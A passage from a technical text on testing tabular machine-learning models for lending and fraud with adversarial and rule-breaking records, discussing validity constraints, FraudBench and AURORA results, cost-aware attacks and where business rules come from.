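A record that breaks a stated rule may be real. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes AITEST, a tool that generates test data using constraints learned from the training data. In its example, the training data contains no married people under 20, so AITEST will not generate any, which the paper presents as an advantage.

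But a 19-year-old can be married and apply for a loan. If the model rejects such applicants without good reason, the lender needs to know, and won't find out from a test suite that leaves them out. The model may also be less reliable for these applicants because it had no such examples to learn from. Saha and colleagues let users delete or override a learned constraint, but this helps only if someone notices that the constraint is wrong.

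Riccio and Tonella measured a similar error in automated validity checks on images. They tested two checkers, each a neural network that had learned what ordinary inputs look like and rejected anything it could not reconstruct well. For one generator of handwritten digits, both checkers rejected nearly two thirds of the images, although people recognised them as digits. The generator had altered the background, which is always black in the training images, and the checkers in effect treated a black background as a requirement.

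When an "invalid" record makes the model fail, the rule it broke is therefore worth checking. If the rule is not definitional, the record may be an actionable test, and the rule needs correcting.

### Giving invalid records a lower weight

In AURORA, Silva and colleagues keep invalid records in the results but try to give them less influence. AURORA sets a threshold for how far a believable record can be from the original, and records within it count in full. Beyond the threshold, the weight falls steadily to 0.55 at one and a half times the threshold and 0.1 at twice the threshold. It then keeps shrinking without reaching zero. An invalid category code adds a penalty to the distance, which lowers the weight further.

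As described, though, the penalty applies only to records already beyond the threshold. An application with the impossible home ownership code (0, 0.6, 0.4) would count in full if it were otherwise close to the original. AURORA's three tests for invalid records cover only category codes, so the loan with the wrong instalment gets no penalty.

AURORA's partial weight depends on distance, which is a poor guide to whether a record can occur. A loan that differs from a real one only by a wrong instalment is very close to it but still impossible. A partial weight would make sense if it reflected doubt about a rule. For example, a tester who thinks there is a 10% chance that a rule is wrong might reasonably count a record that breaks it as a tenth of a failure.

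### When to test with invalid records on purpose

Pacheco's tool, Eclat, sorts generated inputs into those likely to be illegal, those likely to produce normal operation and those likely to reveal a fault. He defines an illegal input as one that the program is not required to handle, so whether an input is illegal depends on what the program is required to do. A credit model may not be required to score an impossible loan sensibly, but the software that screens its inputs is required to reject that loan. The impossible loan is therefore a good test of that software, because the correct result is clear.

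Invalid records are therefore useful for testing whether the input checks work, or whether the system passes a doubtful case to a person instead of scoring it. These tests don't need an adversarial attack, because breaking one rule in a valid record is enough and the model's prediction is irrelevant.

*FinRule-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for systems that check financial tables. It starts with tables that satisfy every rule, such as balance sheets with five rules each, and then alters a table to break a chosen rule while keeping the table's structure. A small program confirms the violation. Because the benchmark records which rule it broke, it can test whether a system correctly identifies it. Harder cases break several rules at once.

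Obviously broken records make weak tests, since almost any check will reject a negative loan amount. *Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) describes subtler damage to a small sales database with tables for customers, orders and items. One corruption replaces about 5% of the customer numbers in the orders table with numbers that match no customer. The distribution of values in each column, and in each pair of columns, stays within 0.02 of the original. A monitor that tracks only these distributions could easily miss the change, but a check that looks up each customer number would find it immediately.

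In the same database, only some of the rules are in the schema, the formal description of the tables. Others exist only in the surrounding software, so a team that tests just the rules in its schema could miss a check that has stopped working elsewhere.

### What false alarms cost

When a team has not written its rules down, somebody has to inspect the failing records by hand. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people to judge 1,080 generated images, two to an image. The pairs disagreed on about a quarter of the house-number images, even though house numbers are familiar. A bank cannot give loan records to crowdworkers, and the experts who could judge them have other work.

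Developers can lose confidence in a tool when most of its reports don't lead to a fix, as happened at Google. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for bugs in Java code. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of the warnings reviewed. Many of the rest were real bugs that were not important enough to fix. Google later showed the warnings to developers during code review, but stopped in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

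Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers about static analysis tools and also found that false positives discouraged people from using them. Companies now watch for this, and *Long-term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives* describes a common measure, the fix rate, which is how often a recommendation leads to a code change in the same review. Google allows at most 10% effective false positives for the checks it runs during code review, and it disables any analyser that exceeds the limit until its developers improve it.

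By that standard, all three attacks on the overdraft model would have been disabled at once. CW2 succeeded on 80% of about 100,000 starting requests, producing about 80,000 failing records. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take one analyst about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The analyst would find no request that the bank could receive. A program that checks the bank's rules could reject all the records in seconds, but the bank would then have no test inputs left.

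## Why discarding invalid records afterwards is not enough

A tester can run any attack and have a program delete the invalid records in seconds. The records that remain are useful, because they are valid and the model gets them wrong. But a small number of them does not show that the model is safe, because the attack may simply be bad at producing valid records.

In the PGD step worked through earlier, the loan fell to 9,610 and the instalment to 312.14. A filter deletes this record because the instalment should be 319.19. The same loan with the right instalment might fool the model just as well, but filtering doesn't test that combination.

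Suppose a tester starts from N records, and a share v of them have a valid adversarial example within the budget. For each of those, the attack has a chance h of finding one. The expected number of survivors is

N · v · h.

With 3,000 records, a v of 80% and an h of 0.1% give 2.4 survivors. A model that is a hundred times less vulnerable, with a v of 0.8%, also gives 2.4 survivors if h is 10%. The number of survivors depends only on the product of v and h, and h is close to zero whenever the rules include an equation that the attack ignores.

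Simonetto and colleagues found an extreme case in their tests on Lending Club data. PGD fooled their neural network on 22.20% of 4,000 starting loans, but none of the altered records was valid. A search method that accounted for the rules found valid adversarial examples for 97.48% of the loans. A solver used to repair PGD's finished records found a valid record nearby for only 2.43% of the loans, and none of the repaired records fooled the model.

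### Four ways to run the same attack

FraudBench, the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, compares filtering with attacks that follow the rules as they run. It uses four public datasets: Lending Club loans, the online payments in IEEE-CIS, credit card transactions (CCFD) and simulated card transactions (Sparkov). The models are a neural network, XGBoost, which builds boosted trees, and an ensemble that combines different kinds of model. Zeng and colleagues apply four protocols:

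- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules, and every record counts.
- **Filtered:** a checker removes the invalid records after the same attack has finished.
- **Repaired:** software corrects the record after every step of the attack.
- **Repaired and masked:** the attack also leaves immutable features alone.

For Lending Club, the repair recalculates the instalment from the amount, rate and term. For IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, it sets the largest entry in each one-hot code to 1 and the others to 0. Because the repair happens at every step, the attack calculates its next gradient from the corrected record and so accounts for the new instalment's effect on the score. The mask allows changes to fields a borrower can control, such as the loan amount, income, purpose and term, but not to credit bureau records.

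The main attack is CAPGD, a version of PGD for constrained data. It runs for ten steps and can change each scaled feature by up to 0.1. The table gives the results for the neural network without any defence. A valid flip is a valid record for which the network gives a different answer than it gave for the original. The counts are averages over three runs, so 3.7 means 11 records across the three runs.

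| Data | Protocol | Records that are valid | Valid flips | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Unconstrained | 0.1% | 3.7 | 0.105 |
| Lending Club | Filtered | 99.8% | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| Lending Club | Repaired | 77.6% | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| Lending Club | Repaired and masked | 100% | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | Unconstrained | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.075 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtered | 100% | 0.0 | 0.433 |
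| IEEE-CIS | Repaired | 45.3% | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| IEEE-CIS | Repaired and masked | 100% | 4.3 | 0.412 |

A lender who relied on filtering would see about four failures and might approve the model, even though the repaired attacks found thousands. On Sparkov, valid flips rose from zero to 17.0 with repair and fell to 13.0 with the mask. Zeng and colleagues defined no rules for CCFD, so filtering changed nothing there.

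### Why the mask has opposite effects

The attack on Lending Club produced more valid flips when the mask limited which features it could change. Under repair alone, 73.2% of the flips were valid, which implies about 2,830 flips in total, almost the same number as with the mask. The mask therefore did not make the attack better at fooling the model. It probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that the repair does not cover. For example, recalculating the instalment does not fix a record with more open accounts than total accounts, but freezing both counts keeps them valid.

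The result also means that the model relies heavily on fields the borrower can change. On IEEE-CIS, by contrast, Zeng and colleagues conclude that the useful information is mostly in features the attacker cannot change. Repair alone produced about 198 flips, 93.7 of them valid, but adding the mask left only 4.3.

The relevant IEEE-CIS figure depends on the purpose of the test. The 4.3 figure applies to simulating a fraudster, provided the mask correctly marks the features a fraudster can change. A software tester may change any feature, so the 93.7 figure is more relevant there.

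### What PR-AUC adds, and a puzzle in the filtered scores

Fraud is rare, so a model that never predicts it can still be very accurate. FraudBench therefore uses PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which measures how well the model ranks positives (frauds or defaults) above ordinary cases. Precision is the share of flagged records that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that the model flags. A perfect ranking scores 1.

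The lowest possible score is above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, showed that if a share π of the records is positive, the minimum is

1 + (1 − π) · ln(1 − π) / π.

The minimum score is 0.107 when 20% of records are positive, which is roughly the share of defaults in Lending Club data. At 19.6% it is 0.105, the same as the attacked model's score. Under attack, the model therefore ranked practically every defaulter below every borrower who repaid. Because the score could hardly fall further, it cannot distinguish the unconstrained attack from the two repaired ones, even though the number of valid flips differs by thousands.

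The paper defines the filtered set as the attacked records that pass the checker, so almost no IEEE-CIS records should have been left to score. Yet the filtered PR-AUC is 0.433, with a standard deviation of 0.033 between runs, exactly the same as for the unaltered data.

The software most likely put the original record back whenever the attacked one was invalid. This would explain why the filtered Lending Club set is 99.8% valid, since a few original loans may fail the check. A set containing only records that passed the checker would be 100% valid. It would also explain why the standard deviation is only 0.003, since a score calculated from only the one attacked record in a thousand that passed the checker would vary a lot between runs.

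If so, the filtered PR-AUC is computed almost entirely on unattacked data. Zeng and colleagues warn readers not to treat it as a measure of robustness. The counts of valid flips do not have this problem.

### Rankings of models

Zeng and colleagues also ran Square Attack, the black-box random search, on all three model families. The table gives PR-AUC for two of the datasets.

| Model | IEEE-CIS, unconstrained | IEEE-CIS, filtered | Lending Club, unconstrained | Lending Club, filtered |
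|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.109 | 0.432 | 0.121 | 0.305 |
| XGBoost | 0.037 | 0.548 | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.063 | 0.516 | 0.139 | 0.367 |

Filtering reverses the models' ranking on IEEE-CIS, moving XGBoost from last to first. On Lending Club, it moves the ensemble ahead of XGBoost. XGBoost ranks first on the other two datasets under both protocols. But if the filtered scores come mostly from original records, the rankings may have changed only because the best model on ordinary data is not always the best under attack. Choosing a model for its robustness would require repeating the comparison with repair at every step.

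Measured robustness also depends on the choice of attack. Square Attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774 on CCFD, the highest of the three families. HopSkipJump, a black-box attack that needs only the model's predicted labels, reduced XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.002. The two attacks may have changed the records by different amounts, but XGBoost's lead under Square Attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

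### Defences

FraudBench tests two defences for the neural network and includes the ensemble for comparison. Adversarial training adds attacked records to training. Z-score validation checks how many standard deviations a value is from the average. The scores below are PR-AUC under the repaired and masked attack, except on CCFD, where the attack was unconstrained.

| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Z-score validation | Ensemble |
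|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped most on Lending Club, where the retrained model scored 0.316 under attack, slightly above the undefended model's 0.308 on unaltered loans. Retraining may have led the model to rely on fields that a borrower cannot change. It may also have made the model resistant only to this ten-step attack, so the model needs testing with a longer or different one. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were smaller, at 0.041 and 0.076, but still exceeded the standard deviations between runs.

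The failure of z-score validation is unsurprising. If the scaled units are standard deviations, the attack moves each value by at most 0.1 standard deviations, which is too little to make an ordinary value look unusual. The ensemble's low scores are harder to interpret because CAPGD cannot attack XGBoost directly and the table does not list the attack used on the ensemble.

### How far to trust the counts

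Zeng and colleagues used a 10% subsample of the data and three random seeds, which they acknowledge may be too few for very unbalanced datasets. On CCFD, the undefended neural network's clean PR-AUC was 0.683 with a standard deviation of 0.189, so small differences on that dataset mean little. The gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 on Lending Club is far too large to be due to chance. The fall from 93.7 to 4.3 on IEEE-CIS is also large, but the lower figure represents only 13 records over three runs.

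A budget of 0.1 in scaled units does not correspond to a fixed amount of money. If the unit is one standard deviation and loan amounts have a standard deviation of 9,000, the loan in the running example can change by 900. Under the min-max scaling used earlier, it could change by 3,900. If the number of open accounts has a standard deviation of 5, a budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows a change of only half an account, which rules out any whole-number change. Zeng and colleagues suggest using budgets that reflect money and the attacker's costs.

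The procedure limits each change to 0.1 but does not check this budget again after the repair, so a recalculated instalment can end up slightly outside it. The budget may also prevent any change to one-hot codes. If the entries remain 0 and 1, an attack can turn (0, 1, 0) into (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) at most, and the repair turns it back into (0, 1, 0). The attack could then never change the purpose of a loan, although the borrower can. A search that tried whole categories might find more failures.

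### Measures to report together

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 44 of the 53 studies in their review address validity, but some make only simple assumptions about it. A statement that a study "considered constraints" therefore cannot replace figures on validity.

Suppose an attack on 1,000 correctly classified records flips the answer for 400. Of the records it produces, 300 are valid, and 50 of those also flip the answer. The gross success rate is 40%, the valid share is 30% and the valid success rate is 5%. FraudBench also reports a filtered success rate, the share of flips that are valid, which here is 50 out of 400, or 12.5%.

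The valid success rate is the most important of these, but a low value could mean either a robust model or a weak attack. If the valid share is also low, that suggests a weak attack. The filtered success rate can mislead on its own. It was 100% for the masked attack on IEEE-CIS, but that attack produced only 4.3 flips per run.

Testers also need to count valid flips directly, because they cannot infer that count from the separate rates of valid records and flips. On a random forest for network traffic, Simonetto and colleagues found that the tree attack produced valid records for 79.36% of starting records and flipped the answer for 13.02%, but produced no valid record that flipped the answer.

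FraudBench counts every changed answer as a flip, even if the original answer was wrong and the new one is right. Starting only from correctly classified records avoids this. FraudBench's main results also report the number of valid flips but not the number of starting records, which a reader needs to calculate a valid success rate.

Comparing PR-AUC before and after the attack shows how much the attack worsened the model's ranking of records. On CCFD, CAPGD lowered PR-AUC from 0.683 to 0.598 without changing any of the model's classifications, because scores can change order without crossing the threshold. That order matters to a bank whose staff review the most suspicious payments first.

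### AURORA's discount

Instead of filtering out invalid records, AURORA gives distant ones less weight. Silva and colleagues turn the results into a robustness score, which is 100 minus the average of three percentages:

- targeted success, the share of records that the attack pushes into a chosen class;
- the share of answers that change;
- the relative loss of accuracy.

AURORA applies its distance discount to targeted success and changed answers, but not to the loss of accuracy. It calculates the discount for each attack as a whole, using median distances, so a minority of wildly invalid records may not affect the discount.

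Silva and colleagues tested a boosted-tree model for detecting network intrusions on 1,000 records. HopSkipJump, running without rules, changed 81.8% of the answers. Some entries in its category codes reached 247,739, when the only permitted values are 0 and 1. AURORA discounted the 81.8% to 0.12% but left the loss of accuracy at 81.07%. AURORA's worst-case score, which uses the most effective attack for each percentage, was therefore

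100 − (0.14 + 0.12 + 81.07)/3 = 72.9.

Almost all of the 27 points deducted came from invalid records. With attacks that respected the category codes, the worst-case score was only 13. The discount made the model look safer when the attacks produced more invalid records, which is the same error as treating a small number of surviving records as a sign of safety. Silva and colleagues present the higher score as an example of how a user could misjudge a model.

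The score of 13 comes from A2PM, an attack for tabular data that follows the data's structure as it alters records. It changed 89.2% of the answers. Boundary Attack, another black-box method, changed 68.8% without rules but only 9.4% when the researchers corrected its records at the end.

In other cases the discount has no effect. In *Robust Machine Learning Against Adversarial Attacks*, a dissertation on an earlier version of AURORA, Silva (2025) tested a similar model on 100 records with more features. Some features had very large values, which raised the distance threshold to 1,277,308. HopSkipJump changed 76% of the model's answers, and these changes counted in full because its records were at a distance of only 802. After Silva rounded the whole-number fields and corrected the category codes, only 5% of the answers changed.

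The worst-case score in that study was 48, but the same formula gives 94 when only the attacks with corrected records are included. Invalid records therefore made this model look much weaker, whereas in the later study they made the model look much stronger.

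## Valid records that still tell the tester little

An attack that repairs its records to satisfy business rules can produce thousands of valid failures, as FraudBench's attack did on Lending Club data. Some of those failures may involve changes that no applicant could make or would think worth making. In others, the model's new answer may be correct for the changed record.

To simulate a dishonest applicant, a valid record must be one the applicant could change their details to match, with enough to gain to justify doing so. The change must not alter the correct answer, and the record must get past anyone who checks it. Ordinary software testing only requires that the record describe a customer who might turn up and that the tester know the correct answer.

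### What the applicant can change

The borrower in the running example chooses the loan amount, but the numbers of open and total accounts come from the credit bureau's file. A record with 8 open accounts out of 10 is valid, but the borrower cannot produce it by filling in the form differently.

Attacks designed for images do not account for this difference. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, ran several of them on US census records. One of them, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change to a record that flips the model's prediction. Against a neural network that predicts income, it changed the person's race in 648 of 6,513 records, sex in 345 and marital status in 1,096. PGD and two other attacks did not change these fields, but only because they could not switch a one-hot category. Freezing the immutable features prevents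 such changes, but on the IEEE-CIS dataset, FraudBench's mask also removed nearly all the valid flips.

A mask applies to features, but an applicant changes the application itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real objects the problem space. Its examples are computer programs, but its definitions also fit loans. Again, let φ convert an application z into a feature vector x = φ(z). An ordinary attack looks for a change δ to the vector. The applicant instead makes a transformation T of the application, such as asking for less money, and the model receives φ(T(z)). Because φ usually has no inverse, the attacker cannot simply calculate which application would produce x + δ, and there may be several or none.

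Suppose a borrower has 9 open accounts out of 10, and an attack finds that the model would accept the borrower if the ratio of open to total accounts fell from 0.9 to 0.85. Closing one account gives 8 out of 10, or 0.8, and opening one gives 10 out of 11, or about 0.91. A ratio of exactly 0.85 requires a total that is a multiple of 20. The borrower would have to open ten accounts and close two, which gives 17 out of 20.

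Ten new accounts would also change other features, such as the number of recent credit checks. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features and write them as η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

In software, adding a function call to a program may mean importing the code that the call needs. Similarly, in lending, if the borrower asks for 9,900, the lender's software changes the instalment to 328.82 whether or not that helps the attack. Such side effects can move the score either way, so the tester has to run the model on the finished record.

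Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone designing an attack to specify four things:

- the transformations available to the attacker;
- the meaning that the object must keep;
- what makes the object plausible to a person who inspects it;
- the automatic preprocessing that the attack must survive.

Preprocessing can undo a small change. If the lender rounds income to the nearest 100, an attack that depends on changing income from 30,000 to 30,020 fails.

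They also prove that an adversarial feature vector is necessary for an attack on the real object but not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the attacker has a transformation for every permitted change to the vector. Images meet this condition because an attacker can alter each pixel separately. A loan application meets it only for fields that pass straight from the form to the model, such as the purpose of the loan.

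By the theorem, a tester who proves that no adversarial vector exists can rule out attacks on real applications. But failing to find such a vector doesn't prove that none exists, and the conclusion does not hold if the rules on features forbid changes that an applicant could make. A more direct method is to alter the raw fields, run the lender's own feature code on them and give the result to the model. All the derived features then agree with the form, although the attack may no longer be able to use gradients.

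### What the change costs

A borrower cannot edit a credit bureau's file but may be able to pay to influence it. In credit piggybacking, somebody with a good credit history shares an account with a buyer for a fee. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, by Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, puts a price on this and on other changes to a record. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves a credit score halfway to the maximum of 1, so a score of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after one deal and 0.875 after two. An applicant for a $10,000 loan would break even after one deal and lose $10,000 after two, but an applicant for $400,000 might buy both.

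Let c(x, x′) be the cost of changing record x into x′, and let g(x′) be the attacker's gain if x′ succeeds. The utility, or profit, is

u = g(x′) − c(x, x′).

An attack counts if it flips the answer and u is at least τ, the smallest profit the attacker will accept. If the gain is the same before and after the change, this becomes

c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

The right-hand side replaces the fixed perturbation budget ε, so the attacker can spend more on a record that is worth more. Unlike a distance, the cost of a change can differ from the cost of reversing it.

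For card fraud, Kireev and colleagues assume that an attacker pays $0.10 to change the device type, $0.20 to change the email domain and $20 to change the card type, and gains the amount of the payment. The table applies these prices to two payments.

| Changes needed to fool the model | Cost | Profit on a $15 payment | Profit on a $200 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | $0.10 | $14.90 | $199.90 |
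| Device and email | $0.30 | $14.70 | $199.70 |
| Device, email and card | $20.30 | −$5.30 | $179.70 |

If the model approves the $15 payment only after all three changes, the result is a valid adversarial example that no thief would use, because it loses $5.30. A fixed budget for changes misclassifies one of the two payments. A $10 limit excludes the payment that earns the thief $179.70, and a $30 limit includes the one that loses money.

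The attack changes one feature at a time, choosing the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. Suppose a new device costs $0.10 and moves the score by 0.05, while a new card costs $20 and moves it by 0.30. The attack tries the device first because it moves the score by 0.5 per dollar, compared with 0.015 for the card.

On IEEE-CIS, the attack fooled the models on an average of 45.32% of payments with a limit of $10. Changing the card costs $20, so these attacks could make only the other changes, which cost at most 30 cents in total. With a limit of $30, the rate was 56.57%. It was 56.22% when each attack had to pay for itself, so nearly all the attacks were profitable. On a dataset for detecting Twitter bots, the attack succeeded on 87.00% of accounts without a cost limit, but on only 21.63% when it had to pay for itself. The lower figure assumes that each follower is worth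 $1, and a higher value would make more attacks profitable.

The prices are rough, but a defender needs only a lower bound, because a model that resists an attacker with cheap tools also resists one who pays more for the same changes. The attacker's gain is harder to set for loans. Kireev and colleagues use the whole amount borrowed, which suits a thief who will never repay. The borrower in the running example would repay 11,957.04 on a loan of 10,000 and so gains only the use of the money, which would justify much less spending. The experiments by Kireev and colleagues also avoid features that depend on each other, so a tester who adopts their approach must still add the business rules.

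### Whether the old answer still holds

Attacks reuse the original record's label, which may no longer be correct after the attack changes the record. If an attack changes an applicant's status to "unemployed" and the model rejects the applicant, the rejection may be correct, and retraining the model to accept such applicants could make it worse.

The 2024 study by He and colleagues contains a more extreme case, using data from COMPAS, a US system that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. DeepFool started with the record of an 83-year-old Hispanic man with no prior offences, whom the model correctly classed as medium-low risk. It changed his age to 18, his prior offences to 38 and his race to African-American, and the model then classed him as high risk. The age band also changed to "Less than 25", so the record passes a check that the two age fields agree. The study counts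 this as a misclassification, but "high" is not obviously wrong for an 18-year-old with 38 prior offences.

The correct decision on a loan application can depend on whether a changed field is true. If an unemployed applicant falsely writes "employed", their ability to repay hasn't changed, so the correct decision is the same as before. An applicant who has found a job is a different risk, and the correct decision may change. Both submit the same record, so the tester has to decide which applicant the test represents.

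Kireev and colleagues deliberately do not require the correct answer to stay the same, because they argue that a feasible attack within the attacker's budget is a threat either way. This works for card fraud, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud whichever phone the thief uses. It works less well for loans. If a rejected applicant starts earning more and the model then accepts them, the lender may have gained a good customer.

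A tester can often check whether an altered program has kept the original's meaning. Pierazzi and colleagues define preserved meaning by a set of automated tests that both programs must pass, such as producing the same output from the same input. A lender cannot check an altered loan record this way, because it cannot issue a loan to an applicant who does not exist and see whether they repay.

The tester therefore has to get the correct answer from another source. The original borrower's repayment is only weak evidence that approving the loan was wise, because someone with a 30% risk of default will usually repay. An expert can judge the altered record but may rely on the same rules of thumb as the model. Company policy settles some cases, such as a request above a fixed ceiling.

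A tester can sometimes find an error without knowing the correct answer for either of two records. Suppose the model accepts the loan of 10,000 but rejects one of 9,900 with an instalment of 328.82, and nothing else differs. Unless the lender has a reason to prefer the larger loan, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the tester can report the pair.

### Whether a person would notice

Some lenders have staff who read applications before paying out. To hide changes in fields that an expert is likely to ignore, Ballet and colleagues measure how noticeable a change r is by giving each feature a weight:

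d(r) = ‖r ⊙ v‖ₚ.

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each weight in v is the size of the correlation between a feature and the label, rescaled so that v has length 1. Suppose income has a weight of 0.5 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.02. Moving scaled income by 0.1 adds a weighted change of 0.05, while moving the number of pets by 0.5 adds only 0.01. The LowProFool attack minimises the loss for the desired answer plus a multiple of d(r).

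On Lending Club data, LowProFool fooled a neural network on 94.4% of the test loans. Its average change was larger than DeepFool's (0.124 against 0.107), but its weighted change was smaller (0.014 against 0.024). The smaller weighted change is weak evidence that people would miss the changes, because LowProFool minimises that figure and DeepFool does not. Ballet and colleagues did not show the records to any experts. A loan officer would probably notice an implausible value, such as 40 pets, even in a field that has little to do with repayment.

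LowProFool did less well on other measures. In the 2024 study, He and colleagues propose seven properties of an imperceptible attack. Three concern immutable fields, permitted values and dependencies between fields, so they overlap with mutability and validity. The other four are the size of the change, the number of fields changed, the distance from the data's usual pattern and the amount of change in fields that normally vary little. On two medical datasets, LowProFool was the worst overall on these four of the three attacks with no fixed budget. It raised one patient's body mass index from around 30 to 67.1. That value is possible, so it breaks no definition, but a doctor would check it.

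The usual measure of distance from the data's pattern is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. For a record z, with the data's average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant one standard deviation above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05 from the average. An applicant one standard deviation above average on income and one below on loan amount has a distance of 3.16, although both applicants are equally far from the average in a straight line.

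He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, use this distance to identify outliers. Their attack compresses each record into a short code with a variational autoencoder, a neural network trained to rebuild records from such codes. It then alters the code and rebuilds the record. They compare this attack with FGSM, which takes one large gradient step. The results below are for neural networks.

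| Data | Attack | Flipped answers | Outliers | Reported in-distribution success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census | FGSM | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| US census | Altered code | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| German credit | PGD | 89.5% | 21.3% | 70.4% |
| German credit | Altered code | 9.4% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

The last column multiplies the share of flips by the share of records that are not outliers, which assumes that the two are unrelated. On the census data, the conclusion holds without that assumption, because FGSM's true figure must be between 17.6% and 21.8%, and the other attack's between 34.5% and 51.0%.

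The German credit result is less encouraging, because the autoencoder rebuilds only 74% of category values correctly on this dataset of 1,000 records. Each applicant has 11 category fields, so passing a record through the network gets about three of them wrong before any attack begins. None of the attacked records counted as an outlier, so passing the outlier check does not show that a record has kept the applicant's details.

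The outlier test as printed also has an error, because it compares the distance with a cutoff meant for the squared distance. For the census data, where each code has 16 numbers, the cutoff is 26.3 when it should be 5.1. If the software does the same, the true outlier rates are higher than reported. The test also measures distance between codes in the researchers' own network, which may not match what a loan officer finds odd.

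Researchers disagree about whether imperceptibility is a useful criterion for attacks on tabular data. Ballet and colleagues consider it the key to a successful attack. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* calls it ill-defined and possibly irrelevant. It is unclear whether a switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is perceptible. And a thief who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 without triggering the fraud detector has succeeded, even if the change is easy to see.

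The objection is strong against measures of distance from the original record, because a reviewer normally sees only the altered application and has nothing to compare it with. The exception is a rejected applicant who applies again with a higher income, since the lender may still have the first form. Otherwise, an application can raise suspicion only if it looks odd by itself or conflicts with other documents, and this can affect the attacker's profit. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss due to detection from the attacker's gain. If a reviewer stops a $200 payment half the time, the expected gain is $100. If nobody reviews payments, it doesn't matter whether they would look plausible to a person.

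A record's distance from the data may also help a tester estimate how often similar applicants will appear, but an unusual record, such as the married 19-year-old's, can still be a good test.

### Five altered applications

Suppose an applicant who does not intend to repay asks for 10,000, and the model correctly rejects the application. The lender's staff read every application that the model accepts. The altered applications below are all valid, and the model accepts them all. The fourth is based on a different applicant's application, which the model had also correctly rejected.

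| Altered application | Condition it fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant asks for 9,900, and the lender recalculates the instalment as 328.82. | None | Anyone can ask for less, the change costs nothing, the applicant still won't repay, and the application looks ordinary. |
| The bureau's file shows no late payments instead of three. | Reachability | The applicant cannot remove correct entries from the file. |
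| Two piggybacking deals raise the applicant's credit score from 0.5 to 0.875. | Cost | The deals cost 20,000 and the loan is worth 10,000. |
| An applicant with a low income takes a second job and reports the higher income. | Unchanged correct answer | The applicant may now be able to repay, so accepting the application may be right. |
| The applicant claims an income of 900,000 a year. | Plausibility | A reviewer would ask why someone with that income wants 10,000 at 1% a month. |

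## Where the rules come from, and what happens when they are wrong

Whether each of the five applications above is valid depends on the list of rules used to check it. A tester can take rules from experts and documents, infer them from past records, or ask a language model to propose them and then check the proposals against the data. All three methods can miss true rules and admit false ones. These two errors distort a test in opposite directions.

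### Experts and documentation

In a regulated industry, part of the list may already exist. US lenders report their mortgage applications to the CFPB, the consumer finance regulator, and must first run a set of checks known as edits. CFPB's *2021 Edit Specifications* describes four types. Syntactical edits check the format of the file, and validity edits check that the fields hold valid values. The other two types check whether the data is usual. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2020) explains that a quality edit checks whether fields, alone or in combination, conform to "expected values", and that a macro quality edit does the same for the whole file. A tester can use validity edits as constraints, but an application that fails a quality edit may be real and may be a good test.

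Official rules change, and some are wrong. CFPB (2023) published its filing guide for 2024 in August and by November had updated two validity edits and a quality edit. EBA (2024), the European Union's banking authority, issued a revised list of validation rules for banks' reports and marked those it had deactivated for "incorrectness" or because they caused IT problems. In an earlier revision, EBA (2022) reactivated some rules. A tester who copies such a list and never updates it will enforce rules that the regulator has dropped.

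A company's internal rules are often less well documented. For example, the most reliable source for a lender's instalment formula is probably the code that calculates the instalment.

It is best to run a rule as code, however the tester obtained it. *FinRule-Bench* has 16 accounting rules, written by people and implemented as small programs. It also tests how well language models check the rules themselves by reading the tables. When a statement could break several rules, the best of the four models, GPT-4o, identified exactly the right set in 34.2% of cases. Newer models would probably do better, but a program gives the same answer every time and uses almost no computing power.

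### Inferring rules from columns and pairs of columns

AITEST, the test generator by Saha and colleagues, learns its constraints from the training data, starting with individual columns. For a categorical column, it records how often each value occurs. For a numerical column, it records the minimum and maximum and tries to fit five standard distributions, including the normal and the uniform. It keeps the best fit if a statistical test shows no significant mismatch with the data.

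It then looks at pairs of columns. If two category columns are related, AITEST uses a measure called Theil's U to decide which one determines the other:

U(target | source) = (H(target) − H(target | source)) / H(target).

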